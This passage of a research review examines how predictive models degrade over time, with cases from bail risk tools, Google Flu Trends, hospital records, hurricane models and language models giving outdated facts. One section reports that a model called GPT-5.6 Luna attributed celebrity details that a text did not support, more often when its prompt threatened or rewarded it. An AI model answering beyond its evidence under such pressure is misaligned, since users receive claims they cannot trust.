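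These studies show how the reform changed behaviour, but they don't test any tool's predictions. A direct test would compare the rates predicted by a tool trained before the reform with the actual rates among people released afterwards.

### New York's sixteen-year-old tool

New York City had a tool that would have suited such a test. The Criminal Justice Agency, a non-profit that works for the city, interviews people after arrest and gives judges an estimate of how likely each person is to return to court. It updated its assessment in 2003 and used that version until late 2019. Montana and colleagues cite it as an example of how long agencies can go without updating a tool. The assessment predicts missed court dates, not arrests, so the Chicago figures can't be used to estimate its error.

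*Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (2020), by Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York, describes how the two research groups built the replacement, partly because social conditions and court practices had changed. They trained it on 363,732 cases from 2009 to 2013 and tested it on cases from 2014. When the tool reached the courts in 2019, its training data were six to ten years old, and the test had shown only how well it worked about a year after the training period.

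The agency introduced the new version in Manhattan on 12 November 2019 and in the last borough, Staten Island, on 2 December. The bail reform took effect a month later, so the new tool also relied entirely on pre-reform cases. The reform law requires pretrial tools to be "empirically validated and regularly revalidated".

*CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Peterson, 2020) reports the agency's first results, up to 17 March 2020, when the pandemic halted the assessments. The tool gives each person 0 to 25 points, and more points mean a better chance of returning to court. Among people the courts released, the appearance rate fell steadily from 97.7% for those with 25 points to 36.1% for those with 3 or fewer. Peterson concludes that the tool performed well.

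The results show that the tool ranked people well, but Koepke and Robinson's objection is about the level of risk. If reminders or the reform had raised everyone's chance of appearing by five percentage points, the ranking would have looked just as good. Checking calibration requires comparing these rates with the ones the tool predicted for each score. The rates were also provisional, because about 60% of the cases were unfinished and some of those people would miss a later court date.

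The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025), which links to a later validation study by the agency, compares the tool's recommendations with judges' decisions from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without bail or other conditions for 88% of people. Among people charged with a violent felony, it recommended this for 79%, and judges released 25% on those terms. For non-violent felonies, the figures were 77% and 42%. If the tool still overestimates the risk of missing court, correcting it would lead to more recommendations for release, but judges already don't follow many of them.

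Sampson and his co-authors don't argue for abandoning risk tools, since judges may also rely on experience from a more violent period. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) also consider judges fallible, though they have a stake in the question because Ludwig led the Crime Lab's work on the new tool and the agency helped pay for it. In Vital City, Sampson writes that memories of past crime waves still drive policy. Montana and colleagues leave open how well judges, prosecutors and police officers notice that conditions have changed.

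## What do epidemics, hospitals and hurricanes show?

The Chicago models overestimated risk because they had learned from a period when arrests were more common. Models in other fields have failed in similar ways, but a past event isn't always the cause. A model can also lose accuracy because the world keeps changing after its training data end, which we call *ordinary ageing*. To help tell the two causes apart, we can check whether the training data include the event and whether the model does better without those records.

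### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used counts of Google searches to estimate what share of doctor visits in the United States were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already measured this share, but its figures usually came out two weeks late.

Google's engineers built the service by comparing 50 million search terms with 1,152 CDC data points and choosing the best matches. With more than 43,000 candidate terms for each data point, some were bound to match by accident. Anything that peaks in winter matches flu fairly well, including searches about high-school basketball. The engineers removed those searches by hand, but they could only remove terms that looked out of place.

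In 2009 a new flu strain, H1N1, spread outside the usual season, and the service missed it completely. Some of its terms had apparently tracked winter instead of flu. The fitting procedure could not tell flu from winter because the two had always coincided in the training data, not because of any past event.

Google updated the model in 2009, and a different error appeared two years later. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season, and at one point in the following season they were more than double the CDC's figures.

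This time the likely cause was a change in Google's search engine. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, so people who asked a general question about flu might also see a suggestion to search for treatments. In February 2012 it reported that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could increase flu-related searches without any increase in flu. This is concept drift, because the same number of searches now corresponded to less illness.

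The timing fits, and searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with the model's errors. The overestimates began in 2011, so the most common explanation at the time, a media scare in the winter of 2012–13, can't account for their start. The evidence is still circumstantial, because Google never published the model's 45 search terms and outsiders couldn't refit it without the affected searches.

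The 2009 update could in principle have given the pandemic a lasting effect on the model, if searches from those months gave some terms too much weight. But the long run of overestimates began two years after the update and soon after the first change to the search engine, so the model had probably just become outdated.

The searches still contained information about flu. Over the test period, the average error was 0.486 for Google's estimates and 0.311 for a simple projection from older CDC figures and the time of year. A model that combined both sources and used Google's recent errors reduced the average error to 0.232. Including the recent errors helped because they tended to persist from one week to the next. In a later exchange, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (*Twitter*, 2014) stressed that such problems are not inherent to research with very large data sets.

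### A hospital replaces its software

In 2008 Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a hospital in Boston, replaced the system that stored its intensive-care records. The new system replaced the old code for every measurement with a new one. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045.

*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) measured what this did to predictive models. The models used data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 intensive-care stays between 2001 and 2012 to predict whether each patient would die in intensive care. Most earlier studies of these widely used records had mixed all the years together, because the public version hides the real dates to protect patients. Nestor and colleagues got permission to see the year of each stay. For each year from 2003 on, they trained models on all the earlier years and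 tested them on that year alone.

They did this first with the raw codes, and then with 68 groups that experts had made from the 181 codes. One group contained both heart-rate codes, and another combined glucose readings from finger-prick and laboratory tests. The table gives the average AUC over all test years and the largest drop from the first test year. The last two models are neural networks for sequential data.

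| Model | Average AUC, raw codes | Largest drop, raw codes | Average AUC, grouped codes | Largest drop, grouped codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

With raw codes, accuracy fell sharply when the software changed, and grouping the codes removed most of the fall. We can be unusually sure that the labels caused this difference, because the raw and grouped versions cover the same patients, years and outcomes and differ only in how they label the measurements. Testing on a mix of years would have hidden much of the problem. The random forest with raw codes scored 0.82 in that kind of test, but averaged only 0.76 on future years.

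Item 211 isn't quite a stale feature, though. A fast heartbeat presumably meant the same for a patient in 2009 as in 2007, but the column that used to record it was now empty. Most models trained on the full history were slow to recover, and GRU-D began to recover only after about two years of new data. Models retrained on the previous year alone were better protected, according to a review by Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*. But once the codes had a consistent meaning, most models did best with the full history, so the old records were still useful and only their labels were out of date.

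Other clinical studies suggest that a collapse this large is rare. Guo and colleagues screened 4,457 publications and found 15 studies that tried to protect a clinical model against changes over time. Calibration got worse in all 11 studies that checked it, but the models clearly got worse at ranking patients in only three of the 12 studies that checked that. All three used data from Beth Israel, and at least two involved the same software change. The other nine each covered several hospitals.

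So a typical clinical model still ranks patients well but gets the level of risk wrong, as the larger Chicago model did. Eight of the 15 studies linked the change to a different rate of the outcome. Only two linked it to a different relationship between predictors and outcome, which is the kind of change that makes a feature stale. The review probably overstates how often calibration fails, because researchers usually try to fix a model only when it has a problem.

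### Models trained on pandemic months

COVID-19 should be a good test of whether an event has a lasting effect on learned models, because it changed so many data sets at a known date. Two studies varied how much pandemic data they used to train their models.

In *Aeolus*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) predicted whether US flights in September and October 2020 would arrive late. They trained each model twice, once on data from March to August 2020 (which they called severe disruption) and once on data from July and August alone (moderate disruption). The comparison shows the effect of adding data from March to June, when air traffic had collapsed.

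All three models did better without those four months, even though they had less data to learn from. The AUC rose from 0.606 to 0.616 for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and from 0.533 to 0.553 and from 0.531 to 0.554 for two neural networks. These figures imply average gains of 0.018 in AUC and 0.064 in accuracy. (The paper gives the averages as 0.023 and 0.038, which don't match its own results for the individual models.)

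Dropping March to June may have improved the forecasts because those months were the most unusual. But they were also further from September than July and August were, and in a different season, which could explain the gain too. Repeating the comparison with the same months of 2019 would help separate these explanations. If dropping March to June improved the forecasts as much in a normal year, the pandemic would explain little of the gain.

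Another result in the same paper suggests that time alone matters a great deal for predicting flight delays. Xu and colleagues trained and tested seven models on flights from the first half of June 2024. The average AUC was 0.639 when they split the flights at random and 0.582 when they trained on earlier flights and tested on later ones. That gap of 0.057 is about three times the pandemic effect of 0.018, and it arose within two weeks of ordinary traffic. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because a random split puts flights from the same day, with the same weather and queues, in both the training and test sets. Even so, 0.018 is a small difference for this kind of data.

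The other study, *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2025), forecast weekly COVID-19 cases in Ontario. It divided the record into three periods: February 2020 to February 2021, March 2021 to February 2022, and March 2022 to October 2023. It then forecast the two weeks after the last period with ARIMA, a standard model that predicts a series from its own past, and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

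Both methods had the lowest percentage error when they learned from the most recent period alone. Adding older periods made the forecasts worse, especially for XGBoost with the second and third periods combined. Zou and colleagues suggest this happened because transmission, testing and policy were substantially different in the older periods.

This is closer to a remembered event than the flight study is, since an old wave of infections could well lead a model to predict growth that no longer happens. But the comparison uses only one two-week forecast for one province. A model trained on the last period alone might have been most accurate by luck, and forecasting a few months earlier or later could have changed the result. The largest error came from adding one older period rather than both, so the harm didn't simply increase with the age of the data.

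### Models trained before the pandemic

A model trained on data from before an event can't have learned anything from the event. It can only show how much the event changed earlier relationships.

In one study, models trained on data from before COVID-19 predicted almost as well in 2021 as in 2019. Kresin, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Became Financially Vulnerable After COVID-19?*, used a US survey of medical spending, with about 27,000 people in each of those years, to predict who would spend more than 10% of their family's income on health care out of pocket. A model trained and tested on 2019 data had an AUC of 0.863, and one trained on 2019 data and tested on 2021 data had an AUC of 0.846.

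It is fairer to compare the old model with one trained and tested on 2021 data, which scored 0.862, only 0.016 more than the old model. The share of high-spending people that the old model identified fell more noticeably, from 51% to 44%, but the model trained on 2021 data also identified only 44%. Most of that fall therefore came from a change in the 2021 data rather than the old model's age.

One reason for this stability may be how the study defined its outcome. The model's inputs didn't include family income itself, but they did include a poverty category, which was the most important feature. A family with an income of $20,000 crosses the 10% line when it spends $2,000, while a family with $100,000 has to spend $10,000. The link between poverty and a high burden is therefore partly arithmetic, and a pandemic wouldn't change that part. The result is encouraging for models of this kind,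 but it provides little evidence about features whose link with the outcome depends on circumstances. It also concerns only how well the model ranked people, not the level of risk it predicted.

Forecasts did worse at a hospital in Palma, on the Spanish island of Mallorca. Crisafulli, del Río Mangada and colleagues (2026) predicted the number of patients in each shift from the calendar, the weather and the numbers of residents and tourists in *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands*. To handle the pandemic, they left out the data from March 2020 to December 2021. They trained the model on visits up to February 2018. In the year before the pandemic, a random forest without weather data had an average error of about 9% for morning shifts, 10% for afternoons and 12% for nights. In 2022, the random forests' errors were considerably larger for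 every shift except the night.

The training data ended two years before the pandemic, so this is ordinary ageing. Crisafulli and colleagues suspect that the pandemic had a lasting effect on when people go to hospital, which is plausible. But the number of visits had also grown steadily as the island's population rose. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict more visits than there were in the busiest shifts in that data. By 2022 the model would probably have predicted too few visits even without a pandemic.

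### Hurricane rates after 2004 and 2005

Insurers use catastrophe models to estimate how much they may have to pay out after hurricanes. Until 2006, these models based the yearly number of hurricanes on a long-term average. After the 2004 and 2005 seasons cost insurers more than $80 billion, the three main modelling firms, AIR Worldwide, EQECAT and Risk Management Solutions (RMS), issued "near-term" models in 2006 for the next five years.

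PropertyCasualty360 (2006) reported that RMS had raised the modelled rate of major hurricanes (categories 3 to 5) reaching the United States by more than 30%, and expected the higher rate to last at least five years. Karen Clark, who had developed the first hurricane model and by then ran her own consultancy, wrote in a review for the Society of Actuaries (2009) that this raised expected insured losses by 40% nationally and by almost 50% in the Gulf states, Florida and the Southeast. AIR also started with a national increase of 40%, and EQECAT chose 35% to 37%.

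Clark's final tally, in Bernews' *Re/Insurer Hurricane Model Questioned* (2011), put insured losses for 2006 to 2010 at $15.2 billion. Five years at the long-term average would have totaled $50 billion, and the near-term models implied $60.4 billion for AIR, $67.2 billion for RMS and $68.2 billion for EQECAT. The AIR and RMS totals would have been higher if AIR had not lowered its increase over the long-term average to 16% in 2007 and RMS had not lowered its own to 25% in 2009.

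The modellers replied in PropertyCasualty360 (2011). RMS said that its model gives an average over many possible five-year periods and doesn't predict the number of hurricanes in any one of them. David Smith of EQECAT added that the result depends on the starting year. Losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010 but about $15 billion a year from 2004 to 2010, compared with the $12 billion to $13 billion in the models.

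RMS's point is strong, as a rough calculation shows. Four hurricanes reached the United States from 2006 to 2008. The long-term average for three years is 5.1, and Clark derived 7.2 from the RMS model. If hurricanes arrive independently, the chance of four or fewer is 42% at the long-term rate and 16% at the RMS rate. Exactly four is about twice as likely at the long-term rate, which is weak evidence against RMS. The evidence is weaker still because, as Clark acknowledges, the modellers expected part of the extra loss to come from stronger storms rather than more storms. Losses vary even more than landfalls, and $13.3 billion of the $15.2 billion came in 2008.

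Smith's point is less convincing, because including the 2004 and 2005 hurricane seasons in the test means judging the new models partly on the data that prompted them.

The quiet spell lasted well beyond 2010, and no major hurricane reached the United States between Wilma in October 2005 and 2017. Yet RMS (2015) noted that more hurricanes than usual formed in the Atlantic in the first ten of those years. Twelve formed in 2010, and none made landfall in the country. RMS was right that the ocean would stay active, but the landfalls that normally go with an active ocean didn't follow. Jara Imbers, RMS's lead modeller, thought it might take many more years of observations to understand why.

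The evidence is mixed on whether the near-term models gave too much weight to the bad seasons of 2004 and 2005. In *Atlantic Basin, US and Caribbean Landfall Activity Rates over the 2006-2010 Period*, RMS's own scientists, Boissonnade, Muir-Wood and Lonfat, based their case on a marked increase in hurricane activity since 1995 and on warmer seas. But the head of an association of Bermuda insurers told The Royal Gazette that the model changes reflected lessons from those two seasons.

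The way RMS made the change also drew criticism. Bernews' *Hurricane Model a Man-Made Disaster* (2010) summarises a Sarasota Herald-Tribune investigation, which found that RMS had brought four scientists to a Bermuda hotel on a Saturday in October 2005 and used their work in place of 120 years of records. Two of them later withdrew their support for the estimates, according to the newspaper. An RMS spokeswoman said she understood that one of the scientists, James Elsner, felt the newspaper had exaggerated his concerns. The two seasons probably determined when RMS changed its model, and perhaps by how much. Recalculating the rates without those seasons would show how much they affected the result.

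Relying on the historical average can also be a mistake. Robert Muir-Wood of RMS told Institutional Investor that the average works well if the climate is stable, and RMS (2011) noted that it is too low in active periods and too high in quiet ones. That is correct, but knowing it helps only if forecasters can tell which kind of period they are in. Pielke (2011), in *Hurricane Damage Risk and Predictions*, doubts that they can. He advises insurers to start from the full historical record and treat any departure from it as a bet, because they can find a scientific argument for adjusting the rate in almost any direction.

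RMS's later forecasts show how hard it is to interpret the latest years of a record. After the quiet seasons of 2014 to 2016, the company expected its next forecast to lower average losses by 5% to 15%, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *RMS to reduce MTR forecast*. The 2017 season then became one of the costliest ever. *How Did the 2017-2018 Hurricanes Affect Medium-Term Rates?* (Imbers Quintana, 2019) reports that adding those two seasons raised the rates for major hurricanes only slightly, partly because changes at the end of a record are so uncertain. The forecast for 2021 to 2025 rose in every Atlantic region. Waters's *North Atlantic Hurricane Version 21* attributes the rise largely to new data from 2019 and 2020.

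By then RMS was blending 13 statistical models, weighting each by how well it would have predicted past landfalls. This was more systematic than a meeting in a hotel, but the forecast still moved toward the latest seasons. That is sensible if active seasons come in long runs, but otherwise the forecast mostly follows noise.

### Remembered events and ordinary ageing

The table sets out which models had learned from the event in question and what best explains the result.

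| Case | Did the model learn from the event? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends, 2009 | No | Some search terms tracked winter, not flu |
| Google Flu Trends, 2011–13 | No | Ageing, after changes to the search engine |
| Boston hospital | Only in later retraining | New codes for the same measurements |
| Flight delays | Yes | Unclear: the dropped months were both unusual and older |
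| Ontario cases | Yes | Perhaps outdated waves, but from one forecast |
| US medical spending | No | Little ageing in two years |
| Palma emergency visits | No | Ageing, with growth and perhaps new habits |
| Hurricane rates | Yes | Too much weight on an active period, or bad luck |

Only the flight, Ontario and hurricane models could have retained an event in the sense used here, and the evidence for all three is suggestive at best. In the cases with the clearest causes, Google's overestimates and the hospital software, something changed after the models were trained. A lender whose model gets worse after a crisis should therefore not assume that the model has retained the crisis.

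In each of the worst failures, the model relied on a stand-in for what mattered: searches for illness, an item code for a heartbeat, or storms out at sea for storms on the coast. A software update can change what a search or a code means overnight, without any change in people's health. The medical-spending model relied on poverty, which is close to being part of the outcome, and its predictions hardly got worse over time.

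Simpler methods also did better in these cases. Three-week-old CDC figures predicted flu better than Google's search data did, and a single year of hospital records gave more protection than the full history of raw codes. The long-term hurricane average was closer to the losses of 2006 to 2010 than any of the near-term models, though it was still more than three times too high.

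## Do language models cling to what used to be true?

Unlike the lender's and hospital's records, which had dates, the text that *language models* (the systems behind chatbots) learn from is mostly without reliable dates. In training, they predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of web pages, books and articles from different years. One page may name A as a company's chief executive and another B, with nothing to show which is more recent.

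Suppose 1,000 web pages a year name a company's chief executive. A held the job for eight years, and B took over two years before the *cutoff*, the date when the model's training text ends. Then 8,000 pages name A and 2,000 name B. A model that reproduced these proportions would answer "A" 80% of the time, and B would need six more years in the job to be named on as many pages as A. Real models don't simply count pages, since phrases such as "the former chief executive" also affect their answers, but the older fact can still have a large advantage.

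### Answers from before the cutoff

*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this problem, calls the mixture of old and new facts in a trained model "temporal chaos". The researchers used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. LLaMa2, which Meta released in 2023, had a training data cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019.

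The model often contained the newer facts too. Zhao and colleagues trained LLaMa2 further on 5,000 questions with the correct answers for a chosen year, without mentioning the year. When they chose 2022, the model's score for that year rose by up to 62%. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions, so the extra training probably changed which stored answers the model gave rather than supplying new ones. Training on answers from 2010 also raised the score for that year, to as much as 2.8 times its original level.

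A simpler method was to put the year and five worked examples in the *prompt*, the text a user gives the model. This also improved the answers, though less than the extra training did.

### When a model has both answers

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gives an old fact a higher probability than a newer one it can also produce. They collected 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 among heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches, and tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion *parameters*, the adjustable weights in a network. For each change, they compared the probabilities of the old and new names, first after a plain question about who holds the post and then after a question with a date.

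After the plain question, the old name scored higher in 53% to 54% of cases for every model. Some models may have had little or no information about the new holder, so the study defines a *conflict* more strictly. When the question includes a date, the new name must have a probability of at least about 5% per token and score higher than the old name. Among the cases that passed the 5% test, the share of conflicts ranged from 4.1% for the smallest model to 10.3% for the largest.

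Putting a date in front of the plain question fixed 61% to 81% of the conflicts, while an instruction to give the current, most up-to-date fact fixed only 15% to 42%. Stating the year is therefore a better way to get the latest answer from these models than asking for the current fact.

The 61% to 81% mainly shows that one way of giving the date usually works where another has worked, because a case counts as a conflict only if a date changes the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the old name scored higher in about 4,700 cases, but only 596 of them were conflicts. In the others, the new name either failed the 5% test or did not clearly overtake the old one when the question had a date. A date prompt is therefore unlikely to correct most of this model's outdated answers.

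The comparison is also between two names supplied in advance. When the models wrote freely, they often produced a definition or other text without a name, and neither a date nor any other method consistently made them produce the new name.

Hossain and colleagues also tested where in the network the date has its effect. They ran the dated question, copied the internal values for its last token at one layer, and inserted them at the same layer while the model processed the plain question. At the most effective layer, this changed the answer in 72% to 85% of conflicts. The model could therefore produce the new name without any change to its weights.

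Different models had conflicts over different facts. Of the 1,287 changes that caused a conflict in at least one model, only six did so in all four, so a single list of troublesome facts would be of little use. The researchers also trained a detector to predict conflicts from a model's internal values after it processed the plain question. The detector's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, at best slightly better than guessing.

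### Changes after the cutoff

A detector in another study did far better. In *The Geometry of Forgetting* (also listed as *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*), Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters 3,511 questions about 1,342 posts and owners. Each question named a year between 2010 and 2026. For each model, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal values as input. The probe had to detect whether the correct answer for the year named was someone who had taken over after the model's cutoff.

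The AUC was initially between 0.94 and 0.98, but the year in the question had inflated it. Someone who took over after the cutoff can't be the right answer to a question about an earlier year, so a probe could do well by using the year, much as a tree can infer the month from loan numbers. When Elbadry and colleagues used only questions about years after the cutoff, the AUC fell to between 0.83 and 0.95.

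This is compatible with the near-chance result of Hossain and colleagues, because the two detectors target different changes. Their detector targets changes that the training text covers, where the model has learned the new name but still ranks the old one higher. The probe targets changes that happened after the training text ended. Cues that help predict whether a post has changed hands are useful to the probe but much less useful to their detector, because every post in their data had changed hands.

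The probe's success is still puzzling because a model whose training text ended in 2022 can't contain the fact that a club hired a new coach in 2023. The probe must be detecting signs that a change was likely.

The year could still be one of those signs. A model with a cutoff in September 2022 gets questions about several later years, and a new coach is more likely to have arrived by 2026 than by 2024. The three models with cutoffs in 2022 or 2023 had AUCs of 0.93 to 0.95, while the three with a cutoff in June 2024 had AUCs of 0.83 to 0.85. We would expect this gap if the year still helped, but the probe also had more changes to learn from in the older models.

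The type of post could be another sign. The researchers never put the same fact in both the training set and the test set, but both sets contained the same four types of post: heads of government, head coaches, chairpersons and owners. If coaches change more often than owners, a probe can score well on a club that wasn't in its training set by detecting that the question is about a coach. The post's history might help too. Elbadry and colleagues suggest that a related direction in the models' internal values reflects competition between possible holders, and a post with many former holders may well get another soon.

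They argue that the probe reads what each model contains, not just the question. In their main test of this, they asked two models identical questions about posts that changed hands between the models' cutoffs. In 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons, the model with the earlier cutoff got the higher probe score, as it should. But each model had its own probe, trained with labels based on that model's cutoff. Probes that compared the year in the question with the cutoff could produce the same result without any information about the post. Testing each probe on questions about a single year and a single type of post would remove year and post type as cues.

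The same data show that old facts are not the most common source of error. One example in the study is a question about who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. Llama-2 named Thomas Tuchel, who had already left before its cutoff. Across the six models, the study counts 2,989 wrong answers about posts that had changed hands since the cutoff:

| Whom the model named | Share of wrong answers |
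|---|---|
| Someone who had left the post before the cutoff | 15% |
| The person who held the post at the cutoff | 13% |
| Nobody on record as a holder of the post | 72% |

When these models named a real holder, they named someone already out of date at the cutoff slightly more often than the last holder their training text could have covered. But most of their errors were names that had never been right. A model's confidence doesn't reliably reveal old answers, since about 31% of the answers in the first row had higher confidence than a typical correct answer.

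A date prompt can't supply a fact from after the cutoff, so the model has to get it from a search or from more training. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented news dated 2030 to 2035. They also used pairs of answers in which the preferred answer gave the new fact and the rejected one was outdated, a refusal or a fabrication. This raised accuracy by about 14 points over earlier methods. Because the events were fictional, few of the new facts replaced a well-known older answer that had appeared in years of text.

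### From facts to judgements

A lender would care less about who runs a company than about whether the company is a good risk. For questions like that, the model usually gets a document to read, and the issue is whether information from training changes how it interprets that document.

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested this with the names of 995 famous people. They wrote short texts about ordinary people who shared those names, and asked three commercial models for each person's occupation, age group, country and gender. The models had to use only the text and answer "cannot determine" if it gave no information. For comparison, Wang and Song also used the same texts with invented names.

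Some texts contradicted the facts about the celebrity, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. All three models followed these texts and never gave the celebrity's details. Other texts left out occupation, age and country, and said only that the person had joined a choir or kept a small vegetable garden. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash then answered "cannot determine" for all three every time. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's details more often when the text used the celebrity's name than when it used an invented one, by 17.0 percentage points for occupation, 14.9 for age group and 6.8 for country.

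Checking these answers against an encyclopedia would not have exposed the problem, because 354 of Luna's 359 unsupported answers were true of the celebrity. The gap for occupation rose from 17.0 to 25.7 points when the prompt warned that experts would check the answers and that inaccurate annotators would lose their place on the project, and to 29.3 points when the prompt offered a bonus for specific answers.

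The effect on occupation was 30.7 points for people with steady public attention over the previous year and 7.3 points for people with a spike in a single month. Wang and Song measured attention by Wikipedia page views from October 2025 to October 2026, and some of those spikes may have come after the model's training text ended. The difference therefore doesn't establish that brief events leave weaker traces in a model.

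When a job applicant's profile contained almost no information, giving the applicant a celebrity's name also raised Gemini's leadership rating by 0.28 points on a ten-point scale, from an average of 1.08. Luna's rating rose by 0.22 points, but this increase was not clearly confirmed in the part of the sample reserved for confirmation. Gemini had never filled in a missing fact from memory, so a famous name can affect a model's ratings even if the model passes that test.

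Two changes to the prompt stopped Luna from filling in missing facts. One replaced the name with a placeholder, and the other reminded the model that the person might share a name with someone famous. The reminder also lowered Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7%, even though the texts in that comparison stated the person's gender.

These results suggest that an old reputation would matter most when a document contains little information about the present. They don't show this directly, because what Luna added was mostly still true.

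### Reading news about a known company

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, studied a similar problem with companies. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose training data ends in September 2021, whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. They repeated the test with "Blahblahblah" in place of the company's name and products. They measured each version by the returns from buying shares after headlines the model rated good and selling them after headlines it rated bad.

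The named version could differ for two reasons. The model might have been trained on what happened to the share price after the headline, which would raise the returns. General information about the company might also interfere with how the model interprets the headline, which Glasserman and Lin call the *distraction effect*. In one of their examples, the headline is only a notice that Google will announce its results tomorrow. A model with general information that Google did well in 2019 might classify this as good news.

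For headlines from 2015 to September 2021, the anonymous version earned more than the named one. Having seen the later price could only help the named version, so general information about the companies must have hurt it more than the price helped. The difference was largest for big companies, which the training text presumably covered most.

But this isn't good evidence that a company's past distorts how a model reads its present. For headlines from October 2021 to December 2022, after the cutoff, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Glasserman and Lin infer that most of the earlier distraction came from information about events between the headline and the cutoff. There was borderline evidence that removing the name still helped, but only for large companies, and information from before the headline could explain this.

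### A preference for recent dates

Models can also give too much weight to new material. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models from 2023 and 2024 rank 100 passages by relevance to a search, then rank them again with invented publication dates added. They dated the last-place passage 2025 and each passage above it one year earlier than the one below it, so the top passage was dated 1926.

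With the dates, the average year of the top ten moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of searches. A complete reversal of the ranking would have moved it by 90 years. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any reshuffling would make them newer on average, even if the model ignored the dates. Random reshuffling would also make the bottom of the list older and leave the middle about the same, which is roughly what Fang and colleagues found.

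Their second test is more convincing. They took pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant, then dated the model's first choice 1980 and the other passage 2025. The model switched its choice in up to 25% of cases on average. Repeating the test with the dates swapped would show how many of these switches came from the dates and how many from adding a line of text.

A language model can prefer recent dates and still give outdated answers. For example, a chatbot with a search engine might favour the page with the newest date when it finds one, but otherwise fall back on an answer from 2019.

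### Models with a fixed cutoff

Researchers who test forecasts on past data have the opposite worry, that the model has already seen the outcome. One simple remedy is to tell it to use only information from before a certain date. This assumes that the model can place events in time. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested GPT-4.1 on twentieth-century events whose years it had already given correctly. It ordered every pair correctly, but only 45% of lists of five, 10% of lists of ten and none of the lists of twenty. Its orderings of twenty events were still close to the true order, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

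GPT-5 made no ordering errors at any length when set to medium or high reasoning effort, so this weakness has shrunk in newer models. But putting events in order is easier than keeping later events out of an answer. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman cite earlier work in which later information leaked into answers despite instructions to leave it out.

A safer remedy is to train a separate model for each date, using only earlier text. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They used the models to classify 61,290 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a share price. When the model with the previous year's cutoff rated each year's headlines, a one-standard-deviation difference in rating predicted a difference of 0.283 percentage points in the next day's return. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines,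 the figure was 0.330. The gap suggests that having the outcomes in its training data improved the 2024 model's apparent skill.

Yan and colleagues selected pages for these models by the date when a web crawler collected them, which excludes text written after the cutoff but keeps older text. A page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s, so a model with a 2015 cutoff can still give an answer from 1998.

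Another family of models provides a hint of this. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built chat models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. They had each model complete a list of US presidents to check for knowledge from after its cutoff. No model correctly named the winner of an election held after its cutoff, but some also got elections before their cutoff wrong. The models with cutoffs from 2010 to 2014 correctly named Barack Obama as the winner of the 2008 election, while every model with a cutoff from 2015 to 2024 named George W. Bush.

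Later text didn't guarantee a more up-to-date answer. But Bush was also the last name on the list in the prompt, so the models may have just repeated it. He et al. designed the test to find leaks, and it can't distinguish copying from outdated memory.

### Past scandals and crises

We found no study in which a past scandal or crisis made a language model overestimate current risk, as the refinery closure did in the lender's case. The studies above show only that models can give outdated facts and that a name can change a model's judgement.

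There is good evidence that models retain individual events. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when its shares rose as much as 318% after news of a government loan to make drug ingredients, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. For dates after its knowledge cutoff in December 2023, it almost always returned "unknown".

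Such memories also affected how the model rated headlines. Its ratings predicted the next day's return better for companies and dates where it was more confident of the outcome, and this pattern disappeared after the cutoff. But the headlines came from the same time as the remembered events, and the memories made the ratings look more accurate. Gao and colleagues didn't test whether the events of 2020 change how the model rates Kodak today.

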